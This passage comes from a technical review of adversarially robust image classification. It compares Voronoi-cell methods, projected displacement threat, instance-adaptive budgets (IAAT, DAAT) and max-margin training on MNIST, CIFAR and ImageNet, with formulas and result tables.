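4. If it is not, take the step and propose another. If it is, stop at the current point.
5. Train the model on the final point with x's original label.

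With ten classes, this requires 90 comparisons per step instead of tens of thousands. The shortcut can make the searched region larger than the real cell, because the examples that should stop the attack far from x may not be on the list. But it also ends the attack at the first boundary it reaches, even though moving along that boundary might have led to a more harmful point.

Building the full set of cells would be infeasible for images. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell note that the triangulation describing the cells of n points in d dimensions can have on the order of n^(d/2) pieces, and d is 3,072 for CIFAR-10. Their program instead needs only distances to nearby examples. It searches for these neighbours at every iteration, although the neighbours would change only if the training images did.

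### Results on planes, digits and photographs

Khoury and Hadfield-Menell summarise robustness as the average accuracy over all budgets from zero to a chosen maximum, so a score of 1 means perfect accuracy at every budget in that range. They use the worse result of two gradient attacks, one with a single step and one with repeated steps. Both are weaker tests than AutoAttack.

They first trained small networks on two parallel planes with 450 training points in a grid. The test points lay at the centres of the grid squares, exactly 1 away from the nearest training points, where balls of radius 1 give the least protection. Averaged over 20 training runs, the cell method scored 0.99 and the ball method 0.94 with 10 extra dimensions, and 0.92 and 0.87 with 500. Increasing the number of training points to 6,498 helped the ball method only slightly when there were many extra dimensions.

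For images, they used the same network designs as Mądry and colleagues and compared the results with that group's published models:

| Measure | Cells | Balls (Mądry and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, average over budgets | 0.81 | 0.67 |
| MNIST, accuracy at 0.4 | 76.3% | 2.6% |
| CIFAR-10, average over budgets | 0.29 | 0.29 |

The MNIST ball model had a training budget of 0.3, and up to that budget it was about as robust as the cell model. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell also trained a ball model with a budget of 0.4, for longer than they trained the cell model. Its average was 0.76, and it was less robust than the cell model at budgets below 0.3. On CIFAR-10, the cell model had lower clean accuracy but was more robust to larger perturbations.

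The apparent success on MNIST is scored against the original digit at every budget, even if the perturbation changes the digit people see. In the human study by Tramèr and colleagues, people relabelled 88% of the hand-altered digits at a budget of 0.4, so a perfect classifier would score at most about 12% at that budget. The gain at 0.4 probably comes mostly from excess invariance.

In L-infinity distance, cells of different classes can also share points. Every MNIST digit has some black pixels, so a uniform mid-grey image is exactly 0.5 from every digit. Because the constraint permits ties, this image belongs to every cell, and training may give it any of the ten labels.

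### Cells as a measure of robustness

Kim, Parviainen and Malde (2020), in *Measuring Adversarial Robustness using a Voronoi-Epsilon Adversary*, used Voronoi cells to evaluate models rather than to train them. They were concerned that a large fixed budget lets an attacker use one real example as an adversarial version of another. In their two-dimensional case, a class A point is at (1, 1) and a class B point is at (2, 1). With a budget of 1, an attacker can move the first point exactly onto the second, so no model can be both accurate and robust on this pair.

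A budget of 0.5 avoids the conflict, but it excludes larger attacks on examples far from the other class, such as one at (−2, 1). Kim and colleagues therefore limit the attacker to points in both the ball of radius epsilon and the example's cell. Their cells exclude points closer to any other example, even one of the same class. The allowed regions don't overlap, however large epsilon becomes, so a real example can never serve as an attack on another.

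At budgets below half the distance between the closest two examples, the ball lies entirely within the cell and the new measure equals ordinary robust accuracy. At larger budgets, an evaluator needs to check only the examples less than twice epsilon from the input, because only these can produce a cell wall inside the ball. Kim and colleagues also derive upper and lower bounds for evaluators who check only a fixed number of neighbours. They did not test any of this on images.

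Their main theorem covers the limit as epsilon grows, when the ball no longer restricts the attacker, who may go anywhere in the cell. A model gets a perfect score only if it gives every point in each cell the label of the example inside. A nearest-neighbour classifier does this by copying the label of the closest example, so it scores 100%. Any other model with a perfect score can differ from it only on the walls between cells. In the version published in 2023, Kim and colleagues add that with finite data, inputs almost never fall on these walls for norms strictly between L1 and L-infinity, a range that includes L2.

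The measure therefore tests agreement with a nearest-neighbour classifier, which may itself be poor. On MNIST this is a reasonable standard. *Sensitivity of sparse codes to image distortions* (2022) reports 97.5% accuracy for copying the label of the nearest digit in ordinary pixel distance. On CIFAR-10, nearest-neighbour accuracy in L-infinity distance was only about 18%. Yet on both datasets the classifier gets a perfect score on the examples that define the cells. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem does not cover new data.

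They also argue that, because the two measures are equal at small budgets, many existing defences inadvertently train models to copy the nearest-neighbour classifier close to each example. They suggest that this could help explain why robust models generalise poorly.

Noisy labels make the nearest-neighbour standard worse. *Analyzing the Robustness of Nearest Neighbors to Adversarial Examples* (2017) proves that if the label at each point is uncertain and only a fixed number of neighbours vote, the distance needed to change the prediction shrinks to zero as the amount of data grows. Examples with different labels then get closer together, and a model must reproduce every noisy label to get a perfect score on the Voronoi cells.

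### Scoring a perturbation by its direction

A Voronoi cell only separates allowed points from forbidden ones. In *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality*, Muthukumar, Pal and colleagues (2025) instead give each perturbation a score, called its projected displacement threat. They count a perturbation as adversarial only if the perturbed input is valid and has the same true class as the original, and the model misclassifies it.

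They call a direction u unsafe at an input x if moving far enough along it changes the true class. Let g(x, u) be the distance from x to the true boundary in that direction. The threat of a perturbation δ is

threat(x, δ) = max over unsafe directions u of [ max(⟨δ, u⟩, 0) / g(x, u) ]

Here ⟨δ, u⟩ is how far the perturbation goes in direction u. A threat of 0.5 means that, in its worst direction, the perturbation covers half the distance to the boundary. Reversing a perturbation can greatly change its threat, but doesn't change its norm.

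Muthukumar and colleagues prove that a perturbation with a threat of at most 1 never changes the true class. If a perturbation δ did change the class, its direction would be unsafe and it would have crossed the boundary in that direction, so its threat would be more than 1. A model that classifies the original input correctly but changes its answer within this region is therefore wrong on the perturbed input.

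The converse is false, because some harmless perturbations have a threat above 1. Suppose x is at (0, 0), with class A below height 1 and class B above it. Moving x sideways by 3 leaves it just as far from class B. But the direction 45 degrees above the sideways move is unsafe, and x would reach the boundary after moving 1.41 in that direction. The sideways move has a projection of 2.12 onto this direction, so its threat is 2.12 / 1.41 = 1.5.

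### Estimating the unsafe directions

Nobody knows the true boundary for photographs, so Muthukumar and colleagues estimate it from training images. They choose 50 varied images from each class by starting with a random image and repeatedly adding the one least similar to those already chosen. At an input x, the unsafe directions are those towards the chosen images of all other classes. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so each input has 49,950 unsafe directions.

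The distance to the boundary is also an estimate. If z is a chosen image of another class, the boundary lies somewhere between x and z, so g is at most ‖z − x‖. Using the whole distance would permit moves that end just short of z, where the image almost certainly belongs to z's class. Muthukumar and colleagues instead use half the distance, which they describe as a heuristic.

With this choice, their region is a Voronoi cell. A threat of at most 1 requires, for every chosen image z,

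⟨δ, z − x⟩ ≤ ½ ‖z − x‖²

Expanding ‖δ − (z − x)‖² gives ‖δ‖² − 2⟨δ, z − x⟩ + ‖z − x‖², so the inequality holds exactly when the perturbed input x + δ is at least as close to x as to z in L2 distance. The region differs from the L2 version of the cell only in the choice of examples. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell use the examples nearest to each input, while Muthukumar and colleagues use one varied set for all inputs. That set may omit an input's closest neighbours, which would make the region larger.

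Once the program replaces the true boundary with these midpoints, the proof that a threat of at most 1 preserves the class no longer applies.

### One point and five moves

We can compare all the regions on the same example. The input x is at (0, 0) in class A, and the true boundary is the horizontal line at height 1. The training set contains two class B examples, at (0, 3) and (4, 2), and the estimated threat uses both. All distances are L2. The safe ball has radius 1. Half the distance to the nearest class B example gives a ball of radius 1.5.

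| Move from x | True class afterwards | Ball of radius 1 | Ball of radius 1.5 | Cell | Estimated threat | Exact threat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Down by 5 | A | forbidden | forbidden | allowed | 0 | 0 |
| Left by 3 | A | forbidden | forbidden | allowed | 0 | 1.5 |
| Right by 3 | A | forbidden | forbidden | forbidden | 1.2 | 1.5 |
| Up by 1.2 | B | forbidden | allowed | allowed | 0.8 | 1.2 |
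| Up by 2 | B | forbidden | forbidden | forbidden | 1.33 | 2 |

The cell and the estimated threat allow the downward move, which both balls exclude. But they also allow the upward move of 1.2, even though it changes the true class, because the nearest class B example is at height 3, which puts the wall at 1.5. The left and right moves are equally harmless, but the cell excludes only the right one, because the data happen to include an example at (4, 2) and none at (−4, 2).

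### Separating harmless corruptions from changes of class

Muthukumar and colleagues tested their score on ImageNet with 30 kinds of image corruption, such as noise, blur and fog, each at five levels of severity. They applied every corruption to 5,000 photographs and treated the results as harmless. For comparison, they used perturbations that turn one photograph into another of a different class. They also computed DreamSim, a distance based on large vision models and tuned on human judgements of similarity.

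L-infinity distance separated the two groups badly, because many harmless corruptions were as large as changes of class. For both projected displacement and DreamSim, a threshold could exclude the changes of class and keep most of the corruptions. Projected displacement did this without a trained vision model. The scores for a photograph of a lionfish, with the corruptions at the highest severity used in the main comparison, show both the advantage and its limits:

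| Change | L-infinity | Projected displacement | DreamSim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change of class | 0.90 | 3.30 | 0.64 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.88 | 0.51 | 0.36 |
| Defocus blur | 0.64 | 0.40 | 0.23 |
| JPEG compression | 0.51 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Snow | 0.82 | 2.53 | 0.53 |
| Fog | 0.61 | 1.87 | 0.49 |
| Brightness | 0.47 | 1.41 | 0.20 |

Noise changes an image almost as much as a change of class does in L-infinity distance, but its projected displacement is low. Snow, fog and extra brightness have scores above 1, so they count as unsafe under the model. Muthukumar and colleagues point out that severe weather and digital corruptions remove much of the image's content. This explains brightness poorly, because brightness has a low DreamSim score. Brightening a picture probably brings its pixel values closer to those of many bright photographs of other things.

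Two variants of the basic version use additional information. One uses an automatic segmentation program to identify the background, then ignores it. In one example, this lowered the threat of a corruption confined to the background from 1.4 to 0 and raised the threat of a corruption to the object from 0.68 to 1.78. The other variant gives more weight to changes between similar classes, such as two breeds of dog, than to changes between a dog and a fire engine.

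The class changes in this test are easy to detect because each replaces an entire photograph. Detecting a class change caused by a small perturbation would be a harder test, but Muthukumar and colleagues did not have people label any such images.

The projected displacement paper tested six robust ImageNet models with AutoAttack at an L-infinity budget of 16/255, then moved each attack into the region that projected displacement allows. Accuracy rose for every model, from 25% to 32% for the best and from 4% to 17% for the worst. The paper interprets this as a sign that the region excludes unsafe perturbations. But any restriction on an attacker can raise robust accuracy, including one that removes harmless perturbations. The paper also appears from its notation to have used 16/255 as the threat threshold, instead of 1. An attack could then cover only about 3% of the distance to any chosen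 photograph, while the boundary is supposed to be halfway.

### Pixel distance to collected examples

All three methods locate the true boundary by measuring pixel distances to collected images. Gaziv and colleagues' experiment suggests that this misses the most important directions. Attacks that followed a robust network's gradient changed what people saw, but equally large moves towards real photographs of another class did not. Projected displacement, however, treats only directions towards real photographs as unsafe.

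The score would also be low for the pictures that fooled people. Two ImageNet photographs are typically about 130 apart, so the estimated boundary is about 65 away. Even a perturbation of 30, the attack budget that changed most people's answers, has a threat of only 0.46 if aimed straight at such a photograph. The threat could exceed 1 only if one of the chosen photographs of another class were less than 60 away.

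More data would help in principle. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) proves that if some classifier is robust to L-infinity perturbations of a given size, a nearest-neighbour classifier with enough examples becomes robust to perturbations of up to half that size around 99% of test inputs. However, as with the guarantee by Chowdhury and Urner, the number of examples needed may grow exponentially with the number of dimensions. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell hope to avoid this growth because their requirement depends on the dimension of the surfaces the data lie on, which may be much lower than the number of pixel values. Examples must still cover these surfaces densely, and the true boundary must run halfway between the surfaces.

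Another remedy is to replace pixel distance. *Robust Nearest Neighbour Retrieval Using Targeted Manifold Manipulation* (2025) reports that searches for similar images by pixel distance often fail after even slight noise, and it compares images by a network's internal features instead. Kim and colleagues' definition permits any distance, including a learned one. But a learned distance would make the cell boundaries depend on what the network has learned, and Muthukumar and colleagues warn that attackers can fool learned similarity measures too.

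## Instance adaptive adversarial training: changing each budget after each attack

A training program can also set budgets as the network trains, by attacking each image, checking whether the network's answer changes, and lowering or raising that image's budget. *Instance adaptive adversarial training* (Balaji, Goldstein and Hoffman, 2019) proposed this method, usually shortened to IAAT. It needs neither distances between images nor human labels. Budgets in this section are in steps of 1/255, so a budget of 8 means 8/255.

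### A bird with deer in its ball

Balaji and colleagues argue that no network can satisfy the constraints of adversarial training on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8, because the balls around images of different classes overlap. Their example is a training photograph of a bird whose ball contains pictures of deer, none of which are in the training set. A network that gave the same answer throughout the ball would label these deer as birds. Balaji and colleagues describe the resulting errors on test images as unavoidable. For other images, such as a clear photograph of a deer, a budget of 8 is smaller than it needs to be.

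People saw new classes in some CIFAR-10 images that Bartoldson and colleagues attacked at this budget, so the bird example is plausible. But no deer from the test set lies inside the bird's ball, because test and training images of different classes are at least 56 steps apart. If the mislabelled pictures reduce clean accuracy, they must do so indirectly, perhaps by training the network to ignore features of deer that also appear in ordinary photographs.

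Ideally, Balaji and colleagues would set each budget to the class-change distance, epsilon*(x), which is as large as the budget can be without letting the ball reach another class. Since nobody knows this distance, they use the result of an attack instead.

### How a budget moves

The program stores one budget, ε, for each training image. It also uses a trial step, γ, and a smoothing constant, β:

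1. During a warm-up of 5 or 10 epochs (passes through the training set), every CIFAR image has a budget of 8. A new network guesses at random, so nearly every attack would succeed and the budgets would collapse.
2. After the warm-up, the program attacks the image with PGD within ε + γ. If the network still gives the correct label, ε + γ becomes the candidate budget.
3. If the network gives a wrong label, the program attacks again within ε. If the network resists this attack, the candidate is ε.
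4. If this attack succeeds too, the candidate is ε − γ, which the program does not test.
5. The new budget is (1 − β) × the old budget + β × the candidate.
6. The program attacks the image within the new budget and trains the network on the result, with the original label. If the network misclassifies even the unmodified image, it trains on that instead.

On CIFAR, γ is 1.9 and β is 0.1. The table follows one image through three epochs, with invented attack results:

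| Epoch after warm-up | Stored budget | Attack within ε + γ | Attack within ε | Candidate | New budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.00 | succeeds at 9.90 | succeeds at 8.00 | 6.10 | 7.81 |
| 2 | 7.81 | succeeds at 9.71 | fails at 7.81 | 7.81 | 7.81 |
| 3 | 7.81 | fails at 9.71 | not needed | 9.71 | 8.00 |

In the first epoch, the new budget is 0.9 × 8 + 0.1 × 6.1, or 7.81. Smoothing limits each change to 0.19, a tenth of the trial step. Even if every attack on an image succeeded, its budget would take about 42 epochs to fall from 8 to zero. During that time, the program would train on attacks that fool the network, as long as the network classified the unmodified image correctly.

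An image's budget ε stops changing when the network resists attacks within ε but not within ε + 1.9. The budget is then at most 1.9 below the image's margin, as measured with PGD. The average budget on CIFAR settled at around 11, above the usual 8, with individual budgets ranging from below 8 to well above it.

On ImageNet, Balaji and colleagues used a 30-epoch warm-up at a budget of 16, a trial step of 4 and a minimum budget of 4. The minimum saved time, but it equals the budget RobustBench uses for ImageNet, so an image that changes class within a smaller distance would still get too large a budget. Training the smallest network took 92 hours on 64 graphics processors.

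### Results from 2019

The table compares IAAT with adversarial training at a fixed budget. ResNet-50 and WideResNet are larger networks similar to ResNet-18. Robust accuracy is measured against PGD with 1,000 steps and a perturbation budget of 8 on CIFAR and 16 on ImageNet.

| Dataset and network | Clean, fixed | Clean, IAAT | Robust, fixed | Robust, IAAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 83.20% | 87.26% | 42.36% | 41.16% |
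| CIFAR-10, WideResNet | 86.85% | 91.34% | 44.84% | 46.54% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 55.11% | 63.90% | 19.91% | 17.11% |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet | 59.58% | 68.80% | 25.49% | 24.36% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 50.99% | 62.71% | 35.82% | 22.72% |

The paper gives the WideResNet's clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 as 91.34% in its main table but 90.67% in two others, although the robust accuracies are the same in all three. The gain over the fixed budget is therefore either 4.5 or 3.8 percentage points. The WideResNet is the only network in the main table whose robust accuracy improved, but its accuracy against attacks made on a separately trained copy of the network fell from 62.77% to 58.20%.

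A smaller fixed budget would also raise clean accuracy and lower robustness. To rule out this explanation on CIFAR, Balaji and colleagues trained networks with fixed budgets of 1, 2 and so on up to 8. IAAT achieved a better combination of clean and robust accuracy than these networks. On ImageNet, they compared IAAT only with a fixed budget of 16, which makes its large gain in clean accuracy harder to interpret. IAAT was more robust than the fixed-budget network to attacks within 4 (61.52% versus 50.89%) and within 8 (54.63% versus 49.11%), but less robust within 12 and 16. The ImageNet attacker also had to make the network output a randomly chosen class, which is harder than causing any error, so these robust accuracies are not comparable with those from the usual untargeted attacks.

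The results are now mainly of historical interest because several leading CIFAR-10 models on RobustBench, trained with 50 million synthetic images, exceed 70% robust accuracy against AutoAttack.

### No AutoAttack result

AutoAttack came out in 2020, too late for the original experiments. Balaji and colleagues found that robust accuracy on ImageNet levelled off after about 500 PGD steps. This suggests that more steps would not have lowered it much further, but a network that resists PGD may still fail against AutoAttack.

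No one seems to have published an AutoAttack test of IAAT. *Improving Adversarial Training using Vulnerability-Aware Perturbation Budget* (Fakorede, Atsague and Tian, 2024) cites only IAAT's published PGD results. One reason may be that Balaji and colleagues' project page still listed the code as "coming soon" in October 2025.

Tests of related methods suggest caution. *One-vs-the-Rest Loss to Focus on Important Samples in Adversarial Training* (2022) compared ordinary adversarial training with several methods that treat training examples unequally, including max-margin training, which also adapts budgets. Almost all of them did better than ordinary adversarial training against PGD, but their lowest accuracy on any AutoAttack component was worse.

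In *CAT*, Cheng, Lei and colleagues (2020) tested adaptive budgets alone on CIFAR-10, using a similar rule and a different network. They found no significant gain in robust accuracy over a fixed budget. They also list 56.80% accuracy for IAAT against the Carlini and Wagner attack, which uses a different loss from ordinary PGD, but Balaji and colleagues did not report this figure.

### A successful attack finds the model boundary

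The main objection to IAAT is that an attack tests the distance to the model boundary, not the true boundary. If PGD changes the network's answer within a budget of 8, the model boundary is less than 8 away, but the true boundary may be much farther away or much closer.

Two photographs of birds might each have a margin of 4. The first is blurry, and a perturbation of 4 makes people see a deer. The second clearly shows a bird in an unusual pose, and people would recognise it after any perturbation below 30, but the network has seen few birds like it. IAAT gives both a budget of about 4 or slightly less. This is right for the first photograph but far too small for the second, which the network needs to learn better. Training with a small budget also does less to move the model boundary away from the second photograph, so its budget may remain small.

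The rule can also leave a budget too large. In the one-dimensional example, the class A input at −0.02 has a class-change distance of 0.02, or 5.1 steps. Suppose the warm-up has produced the overstretched classifier, which switches from A to B at +0.012 instead of 0:

- An attack within 8 can move the input to +0.0114, where the classifier still outputs A, so the attack fails.
- An attack within 9.9 can move it to +0.0188, where the classifier outputs B, so the attack succeeds.

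IAAT therefore keeps the budget at 8, and training continues to label inputs between 0 and +0.0114 as class A. If the classifier's decision boundary were at 0 and training did not move it, the same rule would reduce the budget to just under 5.1 within 16 epochs. IAAT finds the true boundary here only if the classifier already has it right. If a network has learned to keep the same prediction when the true class changes, as the robust MNIST models did, the attack fails and the image may get a larger budget.

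The effect of the warm-up shows how much the method depends on the network's state. On CIFAR-100, the warm-up lowered the WideResNet's clean accuracy from 75.48% to 68.80% and raised its robust accuracy from 13.71% to 24.36%. On CIFAR-10, it lowered the ResNet-18's clean accuracy from 89.62% to 87.26% and raised its robust accuracy from 38.08% to 41.16%. The images and their true classes were the same in each comparison. The warm-up may also have helped directly, by training the network at the full budget for several epochs, so the stored budgets may not explain the whole difference.

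Successful attacks are also far more common than known changes of true class. At a budget of 8, PGD left the IAAT ResNet-18 wrong on about 59% of CIFAR-10 test images, including 13% that it misclassified without an attack. Bartoldson and colleagues found that the true class had changed in only about 2.8% of test images. The comparison is rough because their model was much stronger, their count is probably too low, and networks usually classify training images better than test images. But the gap is large enough that most successful attacks on the ResNet-18 probably did not change the true class.

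### Do images with small budgets look ambiguous?

Balaji and colleagues reply, in effect, that the budgets match human judgement. They show training images that have small budgets. Many of these images look ambiguous, and the paper reports that perturbations of 16 turn them into pictures of another class. Images with large budgets have an obvious class, which is still recognizable after perturbations of the same size.

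This is some evidence that the budgets are related to the true boundary. A network is likely to have trouble with images that people find ambiguous, so those images should tend to have small margins. The experiments on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet animals also showed that attacks on robust networks can change what people see.

But the examples do not show how often a small budget is correct, because Balaji and colleagues did not ask people to label a random sample of the images before or after the attacks. Many clear images could have small budgets too. The examples also do not show that the budgets are the right size, because an image that changes class at 16 may keep its class at 8. Researchers could test this by choosing images at random from each range of budgets, attacking them at several distances and asking people what they see.

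The gain in clean accuracy also leaves open whether the budgets follow the true boundary. In *Robust Alignment*, Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) changed the perturbations for CIFAR-10 images that an attacker could make the network misclassify with a perturbation of at most 0.8. This hardly affected the final network's robust accuracy, and a suitable reduction improved its clean accuracy. A perturbation of 0.8 is unlikely to change what a clear photograph shows. Smaller budgets for images that the network easily misclassifies can therefore improve clean accuracy even if the original label would have remained correct under the larger budget.

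Bai, Luo and colleagues (2021), in *Recent Advances in Adversarial Training for Adversarial Robustness*, call adaptive budgets a good exploration, but note that images of different classes in standard datasets are farther apart than the budgets in use. They conclude that current training methods have trouble finding suitable boundaries. Images can still change class despite that separation, as the attacked CIFAR-10 images showed, but Bai and colleagues are right that a small margin may be a fault in training.

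Cheng and colleagues stop increasing a budget when the classifier lacks the capacity to classify the image robustly. They do not claim that their budgets measure the true class, and their explanation describes more accurately what attack success measures. The method may be a sensible way to train a network with limited capacity, but it does not identify which labels are wrong.

### A second classifier to judge the attack

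In *One Size Does NOT Fit All* (2022), Yang and Xu propose data-adaptive adversarial training (DAAT), which uses a calibration network trained only on unmodified images to estimate how far an attack has moved an image into another class. This is meant to keep the estimate independent of the network under attack.

They motivate this with an artificial problem in which two classes form bell-shaped clouds in d dimensions. The clouds have means μ and −μ and the same covariance matrix Σ, which describes how widely they spread in each direction. Fitting the clouds to unmodified data gives the most accurate classifier possible:

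predicted class = sign(xᵀ Σ⁻¹ μ)

The factor Σ⁻¹ gives less weight to directions in which the data vary widely. Yang and Xu then let an attacker move each point by an L2 distance of up to epsilon, to where it is least likely under its own class. Their result is that training against this attacker leaves the means unchanged but replaces the covariance with (k/d) · I, where k is the total variance and I is the identity matrix. The fitted clouds are now equally wide in every direction, and the classifier becomes

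predicted class = sign(xᵀ μ)

For example, suppose μ = (1, 1) and the variances in the two directions are 4 and 0.25. The first classifier relies mainly on the second coordinate and has an error of 2.0%. The second weights both coordinates equally, which raises the error to 16.6%. The two classifiers are the same only if μ points along one of the cloud's own axes.

The result shows how adversarial training can discard useful information, but not how to choose a budget. The formula for the new covariance does not contain epsilon, yet a budget of zero would leave the classifier unchanged, so the formula probably describes the effect of a large budget. Yang and Xu illustrate the benefit of adaptive budgets with a simulation instead of a theorem. Larger fixed budgets tilt the boundary further, while adaptive budgets keep the attacked points near the original boundary. In this problem, the original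 boundary is also the true one, because the classifier trained on unmodified data is the best possible. An ordinary network trained on photographs is not guaranteed to learn the true boundary.

### How DAAT sizes the ball

After attacking a training image, the program gives the attacked picture to the calibration network and computes

s = highest class probability − probability of the original class

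If the calibration network still prefers the original class, s is zero. Otherwise, s measures how strongly it prefers another class. The next budget is

new budget = min(8, old budget × ρ / s)

The tolerance ρ determines how far an attack may cross the calibration network's boundary. If s is zero, the image gets the full budget of 8. Suppose a bird image has a budget of 8, and the calibration network gives the attacked image a probability of 0.55 for "deer" and 0.35 for "bird". Then s is 0.55 − 0.35, or 0.20. With a tolerance of 0.05, the next budget is 8 × 0.05 / 0.20, or 2.

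Yang and Xu start with a tolerance of 0.05 and raise it to 0.2 at epoch 75 and 0.3 at epoch 90. With the same probabilities, the bird would get the full budget of 8 by the end. The schedule lets the network learn from mild attacks before stronger ones, but the picture's true class does not depend on the epoch. If the deer-like picture really shows a deer, the later budget reintroduces the wrong label.

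DAAT came with AutoAttack results from the start. The table shows the ResNet-18 results at a budget of 0.031, or about 8:

| Dataset | Clean, fixed | Clean, DAAT | AutoAttack, fixed | AutoAttack, DAAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 84.66% | 88.31% | 43.66% | 44.32% |
| SVHN | 92.74% | 93.82% | 51.09% | 52.33% |

Clean and robust accuracy both improved, though the gains against AutoAttack are small and the results include no measure of variation between training runs. Yang and Xu also added adaptive budgets to TRADES, a method that penalises differences between a network's outputs for clean and attacked images. On CIFAR-10, clean accuracy rose from 81.98% to 83.55% and AutoAttack accuracy from 49.22% to 49.83%. On SVHN, clean accuracy also rose, but AutoAttack accuracy fell slightly, from 50.82% to 50.59%.

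Raising the largest permitted budget from 8 to 10 on CIFAR-10 increased accuracy against 20-step PGD from 48.89% to 51.72% but reduced clean accuracy from 88.31% to 86.93%. Some images evidently benefit from budgets above the standard one, as Balaji and colleagues had argued.

### Whether the second classifier removes the circularity

Yang and Xu explain that if the network under attack also set the budgets, the budgets would adapt to that network's decision boundary. A separate calibration network can catch a mistake that IAAT misses. If the attacked bird now looks like a deer but the robust network still classifies it as a bird, the calibration network may classify it as a deer and reduce the budget.

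However, the calibration network in DAAT is a second classifier on top of the robust network's feature extractor, the layers that turn an image into a list of learned features. Adversarial training shapes these features, and the calibration network only learns to assign classes to them. The budgets are supposed to prevent excess invariance, but if the extractor has it and produces the same features for a bird and a deer-like version of that bird, neither network can distinguish the two images.

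A completely independent classifier would avoid this problem, but attacks would easily change an ordinary one's predictions. In Yang and Xu's black-box tests, attacks made on an adversarially trained network also reduced an ordinary network's accuracy on CIFAR-10, from 94.63% to 70.80%. Bartoldson and colleagues used stronger attacks on a different model and judged only 7.3% of test images invalid, so an ordinary network would probably reduce the budgets of many images that people still recognise. Robust features should make the classifier's predictions harder to change, but they also make it less independent of the network it is checking.

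Training only on clean images also leaves the class boundary between them uncertain. In the one-dimensional example, a classifier can label every training input correctly even if its predicted class changes somewhere other than 0. So only people's labels for altered images would show whether its prediction at +0.011 is right.

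## Max-margin and early-stopped training: attacks that end near the model boundary

IAAT and DAAT adjust the size of the ball, but PGD still searches it for the point of highest loss, which may lie well beyond the model boundary. Max-margin adversarial (MMA) training and friendly adversarial training (FAT) change where the attack ends. MMA training searches for the nearest point that the network misclassifies, and FAT stops PGD at the first misclassified point it reaches or a few steps later. CIFAR-10 budgets and margins below are again in steps of 1/255.

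### Why lowering the loss at the boundary enlarges the margin

Ding, Sharma and colleagues (2018), in *MMA Training*, start from the scores that a network gives to each class. Let L be the highest score of any wrong class minus the score of the labelled class. L is negative where the network is right, zero on the model boundary and positive where the network is wrong. The margin of an input x is then

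d(x) = min { ‖δ‖ : L(x + δ) ≥ 0 }

Ding and colleagues call the perturbation that attains this minimum, δ*, the shortest successful perturbation. They show that training on the point x + δ* with the original label enlarges the margin:

1. L is zero at x + δ* and negative everywhere closer to x.
2. A parameter update that lowers L at x + δ* makes it negative there, so the network now classifies this point correctly.
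3. If δ* is the only shortest successful perturbation and the update is small enough, L stays negative at all the closer points.
4. The nearest mistake must therefore be farther from x than before.

When L and the norm are smooth, the size of the effect follows from how steeply L rises where the perturbation crosses the boundary:

change in margin ≈ −(change in L at x + δ*) / (slope of L at the boundary)

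If L rises by 0.5 per step of 1/255 and an update lowers it by 0.1 at the boundary, the margin grows by about 0.2 steps. (The formula printed in the paper lacks the minus sign, but the training method moves in the right direction.)

### What a fixed epsilon does to the margin

Ordinary adversarial training lowers the highest value of L within epsilon, wherever the boundary happens to be. Call this value ρ. After a successful update, an attacker has to go at least as far as before to raise L to ρ. What this means for the margin depends on epsilon:

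- **Epsilon equals the margin:** ρ is zero, so the distance at which L reaches ρ is the margin itself, and training enlarges it directly.
- **Epsilon is smaller than the margin:** ρ is negative, and L reaches it before the boundary. Training raises a lower bound on the margin.
- **Epsilon is larger than the margin:** ρ is positive, and L reaches it only beyond the boundary. Training raises an upper bound on the margin, so the margin itself may shrink.

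Suppose an image has a margin of 3 and the budget is 8. An update could move the point where L reaches ρ from a distance of 8 to 9 while moving the boundary from 3 to 2. Raising a lower bound on the margin doesn't guarantee that every update enlarges the margin either, but the margin can't fall below the bound as it rises.

Ding and colleagues infer that training with a large fixed budget should work poorly at the start, when most margins are small, and that gradually increasing the budget should help. On CIFAR-10, a network trained at a fixed budget of 24 had 10.9% clean accuracy, about the same as guessing. When the budget instead grew from 0 to 24 over 50 epochs, clean accuracy reached 58.4%. This fits the theory, though starting with easier examples may also help for other reasons.

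Xu, Sun and colleagues (2023) wrote in *Exploring and Exploiting Decision Boundary Dynamics for Adversarial Robustness* that it was still unclear whether robust training enlarges the margin of every vulnerable point. They developed a way to measure how fast the boundary moves relative to each one.

### How MMA training finds and uses the margin

Finding the exact shortest successful perturbation of a neural network is infeasible, so the program estimates it. For each image in a batch:

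1. If the network misclassifies the unmodified image, its margin is zero. The program trains on that image with the ordinary loss and does not attack it.
2. Otherwise, the program runs PGD with a budget equal to the image's margin from the previous epoch.
3. If the attack succeeds, the program searches back along the line to the original image for the point where the answer changes. If the attack fails, the program searches outward along the same line. In either case it repeatedly halves the interval, ten times in all.
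4. It stores the length of the resulting perturbation as the new margin.
5. If the margin is below a cap, d_max, the program trains on the boundary point with the original label. If not, it ignores the boundary point, because the margin is already large enough.

For correctly classified images, the loss also includes the unmodified image, with half the weight of the boundary point. The program searches in only one direction, so it may overestimate the margin. It also replaces L with a smoother function that reaches zero slightly early, so the attack ends on the model boundary or just inside it.

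The cap replaces epsilon as the main value the user sets. It can be much larger than a normal perturbation budget because the program never trains on a point far beyond the model's current boundary.

### Results against PGD

On CIFAR-10, Ding and colleagues used a WideResNet-28-4 and attacked each test image 320 times with PGD. Ten of these attacks targeted the network directly, and the rest were transfer attacks, made on one network and tried on another. They counted an image as robust only if every attack failed.

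| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy at 8 | Robust accuracy at 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed budget of 8 | 85.14% | 46.47% | 12.33% |
| Fixed budget of 16 | 68.86% | 46.09% | 22.73% |
| MMA, cap of 12 | 88.59% | 43.42% | 11.45% |
| MMA, cap of 20 | 86.56% | 46.89% | 16.55% |
| MMA, cap of 32 | 84.36% | 47.18% | 18.91% |

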